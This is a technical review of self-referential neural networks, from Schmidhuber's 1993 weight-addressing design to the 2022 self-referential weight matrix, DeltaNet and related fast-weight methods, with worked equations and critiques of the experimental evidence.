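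The main experiment followed 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. Each generation took 17.5 minutes on average on a machine with eight graphics processors, so the whole run took about 73 days. Fitness rose, and 24 mutations spread through the whole population. The average number of copying errors per genotype fell from as many as 7 in the first generations to 0.04 in the last 500. One cause was a setting in the genotype that divides training between copying and recognising digits. Several later mutations reduced copying errors by 1.8% to 13% but also reduced fertility by 0.01% to 0.07%.

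In Shvartzman and Ram's experiment, the balance shifted towards copying, the reverse of Chang and Lipson's result with digits. Selection explains the difference, because a network that copies badly leaves more offspring that cannot run. A bad copy had no such consequence under the gradient descent that Chang and Lipson used. Copying and the image task still interfered with each other. When Shvartzman and Ram replaced the digits with random images, the same genotypes made copying errors 2.3 times as often.

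Pedersen and colleagues returned to inherited weights with a hypernetwork, a network that generates weights for another network. It takes a graph of the target network's architecture, with a node for each component, and produces the weights for each node. One part generates a policy network, which controls a simulated machine. Another part takes the graph of the hypernetwork itself and generates changes to the hypernetwork's weights.

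To create a child, a program first copies the parent's weights exactly. The parent network then outputs a change for each weight, and the program adds these changes to the copy, so the network never has to reproduce the weights themselves. It still needs more output values than a trainable output layer could produce. Pedersen and colleagues solve this by filling the output layer with fixed random numbers, much as Chang and Lipson did with the input layer.

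The parent's weights control how random the changes are. For each node, the network sets the spread of a random distribution, draws from it, and scales the result by a mutation rate that it also computes. A lineage can therefore evolve towards larger or smaller mutations. A little noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.001 lets a lineage recover if its mutation rate drops to zero. An outside program scores each hypernetwork by how well its policy network performs, and the top scorers become parents.

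In one test, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. The experimenters swapped the meaning of left and right after 600 generations and swapped it back after 1,000. The best members of the population returned to a perfect score after both switches in all ten runs. Five other evolutionary methods, two of which also adapt their mutation rates, could not do this consistently. A similar test with a simulated lunar lander gave the same result in three runs. In both tests, variation within the population peaked soon after a switch. In a third task, a four-legged robot learns to walk, with no switches. Variation there dropped sharply once a run had learned to do more than stand still. Scores passed 2,000, out of a possible 4,000 or so, within 1,000 generations.

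These results show that a network can generate useful variation in its own weights and adjust the amount, but not that this self-reference is why it beat the other methods. Another possible explanation is that the other methods mutated a small policy network directly, while Pedersen and colleagues evolved a larger hypernetwork that generates the policy's weights. A small change in the hypernetwork can alter many of those weights together. Evolving the same hypernetwork with mutations drawn by an outside algorithm would separate the two explanations, but the researchers report no such comparison.

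Generating a mutation with their method also takes far more computation than drawing random numbers. The hypernetwork grows quickly with its target, because the part that generates the policy has to be large enough for the policy's largest component, and the part that generates the mutations has to be large enough for the largest component of everything else. The largest policy in these experiments had three hidden layers of 32 units.

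## The 1993 network that reads and changes its weights one at a time

The network that Schmidhuber described in 1993 changes its own weights during a task, so each change can affect what it computes next, including its next change, whereas the changes that Pedersen and colleagues' hypernetworks generate affect only their offspring. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) traces the design to a November 1992 technical report and classes it as meta-learning, which means training a system to learn new tasks well.

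### Special units for errors and weights

The network is recurrent. It runs in time steps, and every unit that isn't an input receives the previous activations of all units, including its own. Some inputs and outputs serve the task in the usual way. The designer also gives each connection a binary address, such as 10, and adds these units:

- Error inputs (eval) show how far each task output was from its target one step earlier, or 0 if that step had no target.
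- Analysing units (ana) are outputs whose pattern of activations selects a weight to read.
- An input called val receives the value of that weight one step later.
- Modifying units (mod) are outputs whose pattern selects a weight to change.
- An output called Δ sets the size and sign of the change.

The error inputs are necessary because, as Schmidhuber points out, a network cannot learn a better way of using its errors unless it receives them as input.

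Two hard-wired equations connect these units to the weights. In both, w stands for a connection's weight, adr(w) for its address, and t for the time step. The read equation sums over all connections:

val(t+1) = Σ g(‖ana(t) − adr(w)‖²) × w(t)

The write equation applies to every connection:

w(t+1) = w(t) + Δ(t) × g(‖mod(t) − adr(w)‖²)

The double bars denote straight-line distance, so the input to g is the squared distance between a pattern of activations and an address. The function g has a narrow peak of 1 at distance 0 and is close to 0 elsewhere. Schmidhuber doesn't fix its exact form, but one possible choice is g(d) = exp(−10d).

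Suppose there are four connections, and the analysing units have the activations (0.9, 0.1). The nearest address is 10.

| Address | Weight | Squared distance | g | Contribution to val |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 01 | −1.2 | 1.62 | 0.0000001 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.655 |
| 11 | 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |

The input val therefore receives about 0.656, which is 82% of the weight at address 10 plus almost nothing from the other weights. If the activations were exactly 1 and 0, it would receive almost exactly 0.8.

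A write works the same way and can go to a different address. If the modifying units are at (1, 0.8), the squared distance to address 11 is 0.04, and g is 0.67. With Δ = −0.5, the weight there changes by −0.5 × 0.67 = −0.335, from 2.0 to 1.665. The next most affected weight, at address 10, changes by less than 0.001.

### Why a few units can address every weight

Two units can point to four connections because k units, each near 0 or 1, form 2ᵏ different patterns. A network with n connections therefore needs log₂(n) analysing units, rounded up, and as many modifying units. A million connections require 20 of each. Schmidhuber (1993) notes in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* that there are usually too few units to give each connection its own analysing unit.

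The addressing units add connections that need addresses too, but they still leave units free for other work. With 10 inputs and 30 other units, each of the 30 receives connections from all 40, which makes 1,200 connections. Eleven analysing units, eleven modifying units and Δ leave 7 of the 30 for everything else. With 100 inputs and 1,000 other units, there are 1.1 million connections, and the same kinds of unit take up only 43 of the 1,000.

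This method is slow because the network can change only about one weight per step. Changing all 1,200 takes about 1,200 steps, whereas gradient descent changes them all together. Schmidhuber keeps each task input constant for a fixed number of steps, which gives the network time to read and write weights before the next input arrives. He adds that it would be easy to devise schemes that change several weights at once.

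Long addresses also make reading less reliable. In the example, an error of 0.1 in each of two analysing units still returned 82% of the weight. The same error in each of 20 units adds up to a squared distance of 0.2, and g falls to 0.14. A wider peak, such as exp(−d), would restore the 82%, but then each of the 20 connections whose address differs in one bit would contribute 37% of its own weight. Bukatin and Anthony (2018), in *Dataflow Matrix Machines and V-values*, similarly object that such encodings are very sensitive to small changes in the numbers involved. Units whose outputs stay very close to 0 or 1 would reduce the problem, but they hardly respond to small changes in the weights, which makes them hard to train by gradient descent.

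### Training only the starting weights

Gradient descent sets only the starting weights, which it adjusts after each training sequence:

w(1) ← w(1) − η × ∂E/∂w(1)

Here η is the step size, and E is half the sum of the squared errors over the whole sequence. A starting weight affects E through the activations, as in any recurrent network. It can also affect the changes the network later makes to its weights, so the gradient has to include this effect too.

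The algorithm therefore tracks how much each current weight depends on each starting weight. At the first step this rate is 1 for a weight and itself, and 0 for every other pair. The rates would stay that way in an ordinary recurrent network, but here each write can change them. Suppose that raising one starting weight by 0.01 would raise Δ by 0.02 in the write above, without affecting the modifying units. The write multiplies Δ by 0.67, so the weight at address 11 would end up 0.0134 higher. The rate for this pair rises from 0 to 1.34, and it matters from then on whenever the connection at 11 carries a signal. If the starting weight also affects the modifying units, a further term accounts for the write landing closer to or further from an address.

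Training can thus favour starting weights because of the changes they lead to. Those changes need not resemble gradient descent, and Schmidhuber suggests they could be smarter, but training favours them only if they lower E. He also notes as a weakness that the network essentially discards its final weights after every sequence. A simple remedy would be to test them against the best weights so far and keep them if they do better. He would have preferred a system that has no fixed sequences and learns by itself to divide a continuous stream of input into useful stretches.

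### What the training costs

Schmidhuber gives the computation per time step as O(n log n) in the abstract and introduction, but as O(n² log n) in the derivation. The other companion paper, *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change* (Schmidhuber, 1993), contains the same mismatch. *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* gives n² log n throughout.

The higher figure is correct. There are n² pairs of a current weight and a starting weight. Each pair's rate can change at every step, and updating it requires summing over the log n bits of an address. The lower figure is roughly the computation needed to run the network for one step without training it, because every read compares the analysing units with n addresses, bit by bit.

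For the network with 1,200 connections, the table of rates has 1.44 million entries, and updating it takes about 16 million operations per step. For a network with a million connections, the table would have a trillion entries and take up four terabytes at four bytes per entry.

Self-reference adds only a factor of log n to the computation time of real-time recurrent learning, a then-existing method for training recurrent networks. According to Schmidhuber (1992), that method needs O(m⁴) computations per step for m non-input units, and he had found a way to reduce the average to O(m³). The number of connections, n, grows roughly as m², so n² is about m⁴. Self-reference also needs more storage, because it requires a table of how the weights depend on one another, which an ordinary recurrent network doesn't need.

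### "Essentially without theoretical limits"

Schmidhuber claims that the network can change not only itself but also the way it changes itself, and the way it changes that, "essentially without theoretical limits". *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels* contains the fullest argument, which goes as follows:

1. A digital computer with limited memory works by applying Boolean functions (combinations of AND, OR and NOT) again and again.
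2. A recurrent network with enough hidden units and suitable constant weights can do the same. With enough steps per input, it can compute anything that a given computer can compute in a fixed number of cycles.
3. The network's inputs include its errors and any weight it chooses to read, and its outputs include the address and size of a change. It can therefore run any computable rule for turning weights and errors into weight changes.
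4. The weights themselves encode that rule, and every weight has an address, including those on connections into the analysing and modifying units.

So the network can rewrite its own rule for changing weights, and no separate network above it is needed to do the rewriting.

The argument is convincing, but its conclusion is narrower than the phrase suggests. Both companion papers specify that the missing limits are those on the "sophistication (computational power)" of the self-modifying algorithms. The claim concerns which algorithms the network can run, and it doesn't imply that each rewrite will be better than the last. Schmidhuber also makes an exception for limits of time and storage. These are severe for any actual network, and seven spare units can implement only a very small computer.

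The second step, the emulation of a computer, assumes constant weights, but the fourth step draws a conclusion about a network that overwrites them. A rule that rewrites part of the network has to leave intact the parts it still depends on, as self-modifying software does. That seems achievable, but Schmidhuber doesn't work out how. The second step also implies that a large enough recurrent network could run a learning rule in its activations without changing any weights.

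The network cannot change the measure of success, just as it cannot change the hard-wired equations. Schmidhuber accepts this, writing, "There is no way of making everything adaptive". Some rule has to favour algorithms that lead to good results, and the system must not be able to change that rule.

### Whether training would find such a rule

An architecture that can represent a good learning rule may still never learn one. Schmidhuber calls the work a thought experiment, reports no trained network, and says he aims to show that self-referential algorithms are possible at all. He lists as a disadvantage the high number of local minima, where no small change to the weights reduces the error.

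The equations suggest a likely problem, which is that training could get stuck with Δ at or near 0. If Δ is always 0, the network never changes its weights and works as an ordinary recurrent network. At random starting weights, most writes would do arbitrary damage, so training might well begin by reducing Δ. The network would then get almost no signal to start changing its weights again. The part of the gradient that would move the modifying units towards a useful address is multiplied by Δ, so it vanishes as Δ does. The part that would make Δ grow again is multiplied by g, which is tiny unless the modifying units are already near an address. With 20 modifying units all at 0.5, the squared distance to every address is 5, and the g of the example is about 2 × 10⁻²².

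The network would also have to discover what the addresses mean. The input val supplies a number, but the network receives no information about which two units the addressed connection joins or what the connection does. Schmidhuber remarks that the network has no concept of its n-th weight and can only find out how to handle weights in terms of activations, "without really knowing what a weight is". He compares this to humans, who for a long time did not know what synapses were.

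### Attempts to run the idea

Nearly thirty years later, Irie and colleagues wrote that there had been "few if any practical studies" of such networks. Schmidhuber had moved on in 1993 to a scheme that uses outer products to change many weights in one step, without addressing each one individually.

A small later experiment, cybertronai's *self-referential-weight-matrix*, comes closer to the original. A recurrent network with six hidden units receives all four input pairs of a logical function (AND, OR, XOR or NAND) with the correct answers, then has to answer for the same four pairs without being given the answers. At each step the network also outputs a row pointer, a column pointer and a value, which together change its 6 × 6 matrix of recurrent weights. After 3,000 training episodes, which took about five seconds on a laptop, overall accuracy ranged from 95% to 100% across eight runs.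 In the worst run, accuracy on OR was 82%.

The result is weak evidence about the 1993 design, because the network tested differs from it. The tested network's matrix is the sum of a trained part and a temporary part that starts at zero in each episode, and the network can write only to the temporary part. The weights that compute the pointers lie outside the matrix, where only gradient descent can change them, so the network is not self-referential by Schmidhuber's criterion. It also has no separate channel for reading a weight, and it receives the correct answers as inputs instead of its errors.

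It is unclear whether the weight changes solve the task. cybertronai states that the network can remember which function it is dealing with only by writing to its matrix, but the six hidden units also pass their activations from step to step. Those activations could carry the information, since there are only four functions to tell apart. A run with the writes switched off would show whether the network needs them, but cybertronai reports none. It plans a future experiment with one matrix that the network rewrites throughout, and expects this version to be much harder to train.

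### One neuron for the whole matrix

Bukatin and Anthony let a network read and change its weights without addresses. In a dataflow matrix machine, a generalised recurrent network, a neuron can output a vector or matrix instead of one number, and each connection multiplies the whole output by a single weight. One neuron, Self, can therefore output the network's complete weight matrix, which the network uses as its weights in the next step. Other neurons can take this matrix as input and send Self matrices of changes, which it adds to the current matrix.

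This removes the shortage of outputs, because each output can now be as large as the weight matrix, but it requires more arithmetic. If a network has n weights and every neuron outputs a full matrix, one step takes n² multiplications. Bukatin and Anthony reduce this by storing and processing only the non-zero entries. Their matrix is in principle infinite but has a finite number of non-zero weights at any moment, so the network can grow by making a zero weight non-zero. The storage limit, for which Schmidhuber had to make an exception, then depends on the computer rather than the design.

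*Dataflow Matrix Machines as a Model of Computations with Linear Streams* (Bukatin and Anthony, 2017) gives a small example. The second row of the weight matrix determines which changes reach Self. It starts as (0, 1, 0, 0), where the 1 selects a neuron that always outputs the change (0, −1, 1, 0) for that row. Adding this change to the row gives (0, 0, 1, 0). The 1 now selects another neuron, whose change of (0, 0, −1, 1) moves it to fourth place, and a third neuron's change returns it to second place. The cycle then repeats, with the current weights determining the next change at each step.

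The designers wrote those three changes by hand, and the neurons that output them are constant, so the network learns nothing. Bukatin and Anthony suggest that a network could use the same mechanism to train its own methods of updating weights, but they acknowledge that they have only begun to explore what is possible.

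## The self-referential weight matrix of 2022

A network can change a whole weight matrix in one step, rather than about one weight as in the 1993 network, by outputting two short lists of numbers that a fixed rule multiplies together. The outer product v ⊗ k of two lists of 100 numbers is a 100 × 100 matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢ × kⱼ, so 200 outputs specify 10,000 changes. These changes are not independent, because every column is a multiple of v, but a series of such updates can build any matrix.

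### Fast weights and the delta rule

Schmidhuber proposed networks of this kind in 1991, and they now go by the name of fast weight programmers. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, describe the basic version as a system of two networks. Gradient descent trains the weights of the slow network, which then stay fixed. From each input x, the slow network computes a key k, a value v and a query q. The fast network is a matrix W that starts at zero and changes at every step:

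W ← W + v ⊗ φ(k)

y = W φ(q)

Here φ is an activation function and y is the output. The matrix works as a memory. The first line stores a value under a key, and the second retrieves whatever the query matches. If φ(k) is (1, 0), the value goes into column 1, and a later query with φ(q) = (1, 0) returns that column.

The attention layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, computes the same thing if its softmax is removed. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, with the largest number getting the largest share. Ordinary attention keeps every earlier key and value, so its memory grows with the sequence, whereas the fast matrix stays the same size.

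Storing by addition has the drawback that a new value doesn't replace the old one. If column 1 holds 3 and the network stores 5 there, the column then holds 8. The delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960, first reads the stored value, v̄ = W φ(k), and then corrects it:

W ← W + σ(β)(v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

The slow network also outputs β, which the sigmoid σ turns into a learning rate between 0 and 1. With a rate of 1, the stored 3 becomes 5, and with a rate of 0.5 it becomes 4. DeltaNet, a fast weight programmer from 2021, uses this rule with softmax as φ to keep the updates stable.

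### One matrix instead of two

DeltaNet's slow weights determine what it writes, and they never change after training. A further network could reprogram them, and Irie and others had built such a system in 2021, but the network at the top of any such hierarchy still has fixed weights. Irie and colleagues removed the hierarchy in 2022 by giving both jobs to one matrix. At each step, their self-referential weight matrix (SRWM) computes:

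1. y, k, q, β = W φ(x)
2. v̄ = W φ(k)
3. v = W φ(q)
4. W ← W + σ(β)(v − v̄) ⊗ φ(k)

As before, x is the input, y is the layer's output, and σ(β) is the learning rate. The key k selects the part of the matrix to change, and v̄ is its current value. The query q selects the part to read. The value there, v, is the new value for the key. In the image experiments, step 1 uses x instead of φ(x).

In DeltaNet, the slow weights compute v from the input. The SRWM computes v by applying itself to its own query, so v has one entry for each row of the matrix, including the rows that compute the next key, query and learning rate. With d_in inputs and d_out outputs, the matrix has d_out + 2d_in + 1 rows and d_in columns.

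A matrix with two inputs and one output has six rows and two columns. If the input is (1, 0) and φ is omitted, step 1 returns column 1.

| Row computes | Column 1 before | Column 2 | Column 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| k, first number | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| k, second number | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| q, first number | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| q, second number | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| β | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Softmax turns the key (10, 0) into almost exactly (1, 0), which selects column 1. The query (0, 10) likewise selects column 2. The learning rate is σ(0) = 0.5, so column 1 moves halfway to column 2.

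If the same input arrives again, the first update makes the output 4 instead of 2 and also changes how the layer updates its weights. The key is now (5, 5), which selects both columns equally, and the learning rate has risen to σ(1) = 0.73. The second update raises the y entries of the two columns to about 4.35 and 6.35.

### What the updates cannot reach

The four equations also imply a limit on these changes. The derivation below is not from Irie and colleagues, but it is short. Steps 2 and 3 give v − v̄ = W(φ(q) − φ(k)). Substituting this into step 4 gives

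W_new = W_old × (I + σ(β)(φ(q) − φ(k)) φ(k)ᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying a matrix on the right mixes its columns, so each new column is a weighted sum of the old ones. The same holds at every step. However long the sequence, the columns therefore never leave the span of the initial columns, meaning the set of all their weighted sums.

With softmax, the weights in each sum also add up to 1, so both columns in the example stay on the straight line through their two starting points, even though they are in six-dimensional space. They can move past those points, as column 2 did when its y entry rose from 6 to 6.35.

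After t steps the matrix equals W₀M, where W₀ is the initial matrix and M is the product of all the factors so far. With d inputs and d outputs, W has 3d² + d entries but M has only d², so at most about a third of the entries in W can vary independently. In the usual case, the rows that compute y form an invertible d × d block, so their current values determine M and therefore every other row. The layer then cannot change how it computes keys, queries and learning rates without a corresponding change in how it computes y.

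Multiplying an input by W₀M is the same as multiplying it by M and then by W₀, so the layer computes exactly what a fixed matrix W₀ with a separate fast matrix M would compute. M starts as the identity matrix and follows the delta rule. This version of the SRWM can therefore be described as either one matrix that rewrites itself or fixed slow weights with a fast memory.

The experiments use a version with four learning rates, one each for the blocks of rows that compute y, k, q and β. The derivation then holds for each block separately, with a different M for each. The full matrix's columns can therefore leave their initial span, but each block's columns can't. This limit is much milder, because the columns of an invertible d × d block already span all d dimensions. A row of zeros still stays zero, and a row that starts as twice another in its block stays twice that row. An SRWM whose weights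 all start at zero never changes, unlike DeltaNet's fast matrix, which always starts at zero.

The blocks also remain linked, because they share one key and one query per step and differ only in their rates. In the game experiments, Irie and colleagues found that all four rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, so they were similar at any single step. Small differences could still add up over an episode.

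None of this rules out any particular task, since gradient descent can find initial columns that suit it. But the SRWM changes "all of itself" only in the sense that every entry can change. It cannot set the entries to arbitrary values, and its updates cannot add directions outside the span of the initial columns.

### Learning new images from a few examples

Irie and colleagues first tested whether the SRWM makes useful changes to itself. In each trial, it reads labelled images from five new classes, updating its weights as it reads, and then has to classify another image. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy. The images come from Omniglot, which contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, or Mini-ImageNet, which contains colour photographs. DeltaNet is the natural comparison because it makes similar updates with fixed slow weights.

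| Test | DeltaNet | SRWM |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example per class | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example per class | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, five examples per class | 62.7% | 61.4% |

The SRWM and DeltaNet perform about equally well, which Irie and colleagues call satisfactory because a single matrix does the work of two. The SRWM also uses fewer weights, with 3.6 million parameters in the best Mini-ImageNet model compared with 5.5 million for DeltaNet. The differences of about a point are hard to interpret because the published error margins reflect variation across sets of test trials but not across training runs. Results vary a lot between runs, and some runs never do better than guessing.

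Self-modification isn't essential for this task. An LSTM, whose weights stay fixed while it reads, reached 46.6% and 59.0% on Mini-ImageNet, although it needed twice as many training steps and often failed to learn at all. The HyperTransformer, which generates the weights of a separate image network from the examples, did best, with 53.8% and 67.1%.

A harder test switches tasks in the middle of a sequence. The network classifies one image at a time and receives the correct label one step later. After 74 steps, the images change from Omniglot to Mini-ImageNet. After the switch, the SRWM scored 53.3% and DeltaNet 50.4%. Irie and colleagues take this as evidence of rapid adaptation, a hoped-for benefit of letting a network modify how it adapts.

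A result in the paper's appendix weakens this interpretation. When Mini-ImageNet came first, before any switch, the SRWM led by almost the same margin, 53.5% to 50.7%. Most of its advantage therefore comes from learning Mini-ImageNet in this format rather than from coping with the change. The Omniglot results support the interpretation slightly better, since the SRWM led by 0.1 points when Omniglot came first and by 0.7 points when it came second.

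### Playing six games at once

The third set of experiments used ProcGen, a collection of video games that generate levels automatically. Each network trained on six games together, for 300 million steps in total, then played levels it had not seen. A version called "Fake SR" keeps only the rows of the SRWM that compute y, so its weights stay fixed during play. The scores below combine the six games, with standard deviations in brackets.

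| Network | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| No memory module | 22.5 (2.6) | 16.4 (1.6) |
| LSTM | 28.3 (1.4) | 15.7 (1.6) |
| Fake SR | 27.0 (1.8) | 15.3 (1.9) |
| DeltaNet | 35.0 (1.6) | 18.6 (1.7) |
| SRWM | 34.6 (1.8) | 20.0 (1.8) |

Changing weights during play clearly helps on the training levels and probably helps on new ones. The gains come mainly from two games, Bigfish and Starpilot. On new levels of Bigfish, Fake SR scored 15.8 after training on that game alone but only 4.7 after training on all six. The SRWM scored about the same as Fake SR after training on Bigfish alone, and 9.0 after training on all six. Training on several games therefore reduced its score less.

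The weight changes also have to persist. When Irie and colleagues reset the weights every 50 steps instead of at the end of each episode, the score on new levels fell to 16.1, close to that of Fake SR. Self-modification slows the model. The SRWM processed about 1,700 game steps per second, compared with 2,300 for DeltaNet and 3,500 for the LSTM.

### How much self-reference contributes

Removing the self-modification lowers the score on new levels by 4.7 points, but this comparison removes every weight change during play, including those that aren't self-referential. DeltaNet gains 3.3 of those points without changing its slow weights. The remaining 1.4-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either score. On the training levels, DeltaNet scores slightly higher.

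DeltaNet and the SRWM also differ in more than self-reference. The SRWM has fewer parameters, produces its values differently and has no separate memory. An additional experiment, on four games in which the player sees only a small area, gives a cleaner comparison. Irie and colleagues kept DeltaNet's fast matrix and replaced its fixed slow matrix with an SRWM, with a similar number of parameters. The score on training levels rose from 51.8 to 59.0, well beyond the standard deviations of 2.6 and 2.1. On new levels it went from 38.0 to 38.5, with standard deviations above 3. Self-modifying slow weights therefore helped the network fit its training levels, but there is no clear sign that they helped with new ones. Irie and colleagues describe this result as preliminary because the models are small.

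A more direct test would be to set three of the four learning rates, those for k, q and β, to zero. The matrix could then still change how it computes its outputs, but not how it modifies itself. If this version did as well as the full SRWM, the self-referential part would be unnecessary for the task. Irie and colleagues do not report this experiment.

### Tests with formal languages

Small artificial tasks can show differences between networks that are hard to see in noisy game scores. In *Practical Computational Power of Linear Transformers and Their Recurrent and Self-Referential Extensions*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) tested whether networks can recognise simple patterns in strings of symbols. One task was parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. The researchers trained the networks on short strings and tested them on longer ones, counting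 a string as correct only if every prediction in it was right.

On the longer strings, DeltaNet scored 11.8% on parity and 0% on two other tasks that involve repeating patterns, while the SRWM scored 100% on all three. This is the largest difference between the two designs in any of these experiments. However, a DeltaNet with fixed slow weights that also receives its own previous output as input scored 100% on all three tasks too, so self-reference isn't the only way to reach that score.

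Later work found an even smaller remedy, which is to double DeltaNet's learning rate. For a key of length 1, a DeltaNet update multiplies whatever the matrix holds under that key by 1 minus the learning rate, then adds the new value. With a rate between 0 and 1, this factor is never negative, so old content can fade but can't change sign. A network can easily solve parity by storing a number that flips between 1 and −1 at every 1 in the string. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024) proves that linear recurrent networks of limited numerical precision cannot solve parity if all such factors are positive. *DeltaProduct* (2025) explains that the doubled rate lets a single DeltaNet layer solve it, because a rate of 2 gives a factor of −1.

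So DeltaNet failed at parity because of the range of its learning rate, not because its slow weights were fixed. The SRWM's rates also lie between 0 and 1, but its next key and query depend on the current matrix and pass through a softmax. This nonlinear feedback can solve parity, which a linear update with positive factors cannot. Irie and colleagues write that the power of self-reference needs more study.

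### Learning not to forget

A network that keeps changing its weights can overwrite what it learned earlier. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* reports that an SRWM does this if its training rewards only performance on the current task. The remedy is to train it to remember earlier tasks too. The network reads examples of task A and then of task B, and gradient descent adjusts the initial matrix so that the network can answer questions about A after the first part and about both tasks after the second. Forgetting A then increases the loss, so training favours initial weights whose later changes preserve what the network learned about A.

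Split-MNIST presents the MNIST digits as a series of separate tasks. Among methods that store no old examples, the resulting network did better on it than hand-designed learning algorithms and earlier learned ones. It did not match methods that build on large pre-trained models. The results are stronger evidence for the training objective than for self-reference, since the same objective works in principle with any network that processes sequences.

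The objective also applies only to the sequences used in training. Irie and colleagues noted in 2022 that nothing guarantees that an SRWM's changes to itself will, in the long run, preserve the goal for which gradient descent selected its initial weights.

### Removing the outer optimizer

In all of these experiments, gradient descent sets the initial matrix. In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) tried to do without gradient descent. They start with a randomly initialised network that modifies itself as it acts. A program saves the modified versions, picks one to run for another 1,000 steps, and saves the result. It picks versions with higher average rewards much more often. All changes to the weights come from the networks, and the program only distributes running time. Kirsch and Schmidhuber call this fitness monotonic execution.

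They argue that self-reference matters more here than under gradient descent. A network with fixed weights and enough memory can imitate any self-referential network, so self-reference adds no new abilities if an optimiser can find suitable weights. Without an optimiser, any weight that the network cannot change keeps its random starting value. They concede in a footnote that a network might still work well with some weights fixed at random.

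The first test was a choice between two levers, one of which always gave a reward. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the system had produced a version that always chose the right lever. Hill-climbing, which uses random noise instead of self-modification, did equally well. On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, the self-modifying system improved faster than hill-climbing and eventually balanced the pole for about 100 steps. In a third test, the rewarded lever changed at random times, and a network that received its rewards as input learned to switch levers.

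Kirsch and Schmidhuber take the Cartpole result as a sign that selection had favoured better ways of self-modifying as well as better players. This is possible, but hill-climbing also adds independent noise to every weight, while the self-modifications are outer products that change many weights in a coordinated way. Random outer-product changes would be a fairer baseline. The column-span limit does not apply to this system, because its update passes the values through tanh before subtracting them, which can take the result outside the span.

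The system also keeps an outside rule, chosen by a programmer, that versions with higher rewards should run more often. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether to call this rule a minimal optimiser. It is much simpler than gradient descent, but it still fits Schmidhuber's 1993 point that some measure of success has to stay beyond the system's control.

### Where the design stands in 2026

DeltaNet has had more influence than the SRWM since 2022, and one likely reason is that it trains faster. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that DeltaNet's linear updates allow a computer to process all positions of a sequence in parallel. A DeltaNet layer has fixed slow weights, so it can compute every key and learning rate directly from its inputs. Because an SRWM is self-referential, it needs the result of one update before it can compute the next key, so it has to go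 through the sequence step by step, which makes training slow on long sequences. Irie and Gershman's table of ten update rules includes DeltaNet and a later version that also lets old content decay, but not the SRWM.

*Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou, 2026) deals with samplers that build an object, such as a DNA sequence, piece by piece, so that each finished object appears with a probability proportional to its score. Standard samplers choose the next piece using only the partly built object. da Silva and colleagues added a memory of the earlier steps, using what they call a modified SRWM. In their equations, a matrix trained by gradient descent computes the keys, queries, values and learning rates used to update a second matrix as the object grows. The first matrix stays fixed during this process, so the design is not self-referential and is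 closer to DeltaNet.

The memory reduced the sampler's average error, measured as the distance between the target probabilities and its own. The error fell from 0.243 to 0.055 for artificial sequences of 32 symbols, and from 0.165 to 0.135 and from 0.175 to 0.130 for two tasks with real DNA data. Da Silva and colleagues found in early experiments that LSTMs of similar size were generally less effective than their modified SRWM. But the main comparison is with samplers that have no memory, so it supports using memory but doesn't test whether a network benefits from rewriting the weights that control its own updates.

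## Whether changing one's weights differs from having a memory

A sceptic can argue that self-modification in the 1993 network and the SRWM is only a form of memory:

1. Such a network rewrites its weights during a sequence, and the program that runs it resets them afterwards.
2. A recurrent network's hidden state behaves in the same way.
3. A "self-modifying" network is therefore a recurrent network with a large memory.

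The first premise describes what experimenters do. Irie and colleagues count the SRWM's weight changes among the "memory states" they reset after each game episode, and they acknowledge that self-modification is hard to separate completely from memory.

The second premise holds more generally than it may seem. The entries of a changing matrix can be written as one long list of numbers. Each new list depends only on the current list, the next input and a fixed formula, and a hidden state is updated in exactly the same way. The 1993 network also fits this description, with its read and write equations as part of the formula.

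### The same layer written in two ways

For one common kind of layer, the two descriptions are provably equivalent. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show that attention without softmax computes the same outputs as a fast weight matrix. Suppose a layer has read two tokens and produced these keys and values:

k₁ = (1, 0), v₁ = (2, 5)

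k₂ = (1, 1), v₂ = (4, 1)

The next query is q = (1, 2). Attention keeps both pairs and scores each key by multiplying it with the query, entry by entry, and adding the results. The scores are 1 and 3, so the output is 1 × (2, 5) + 3 × (4, 1) = (14, 8).

A fast weight layer adds the outer products v₁ ⊗ k₁ and v₂ ⊗ k₂ to a matrix that starts at zero, and does not store the pairs themselves. The resulting matrix has the rows (6, 4) and (6, 1), and multiplying it by the query gives (6 + 8, 6 + 2) = (14, 8).

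The first layer has fixed weights and a growing list of stored activations, while the second has weights that change with every token. Both give the same outputs for all keys, values and queries, because (v ⊗ k)q equals v multiplied by the score of k.

The equivalence is exact only without softmax. Softmax makes each pair's share depend on all the other scores, so the pairs no longer reduce to one small matrix. The two forms also differ in what they store, because the matrix mixes the pairs together. Querying with the first key, (1, 0), returns (6, 6) instead of the stored value, (2, 5), because the two keys overlap. Schlag and colleagues point out that keys with d entries allow at most d associations without such interference.

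### A prompt as a change of weights

A standard transformer doesn't change its weights when it reads a prompt, but the prompt can have the same effect as a weight change. Suppose a layer multiplies an activation by a weight of 2. Without a prompt, the activation for some word is 3, so the output is 6. With a prompt, attention raises the activation to 4.5, so the output is 9. Removing the prompt and raising the weight to 3 would also give an output of 9.

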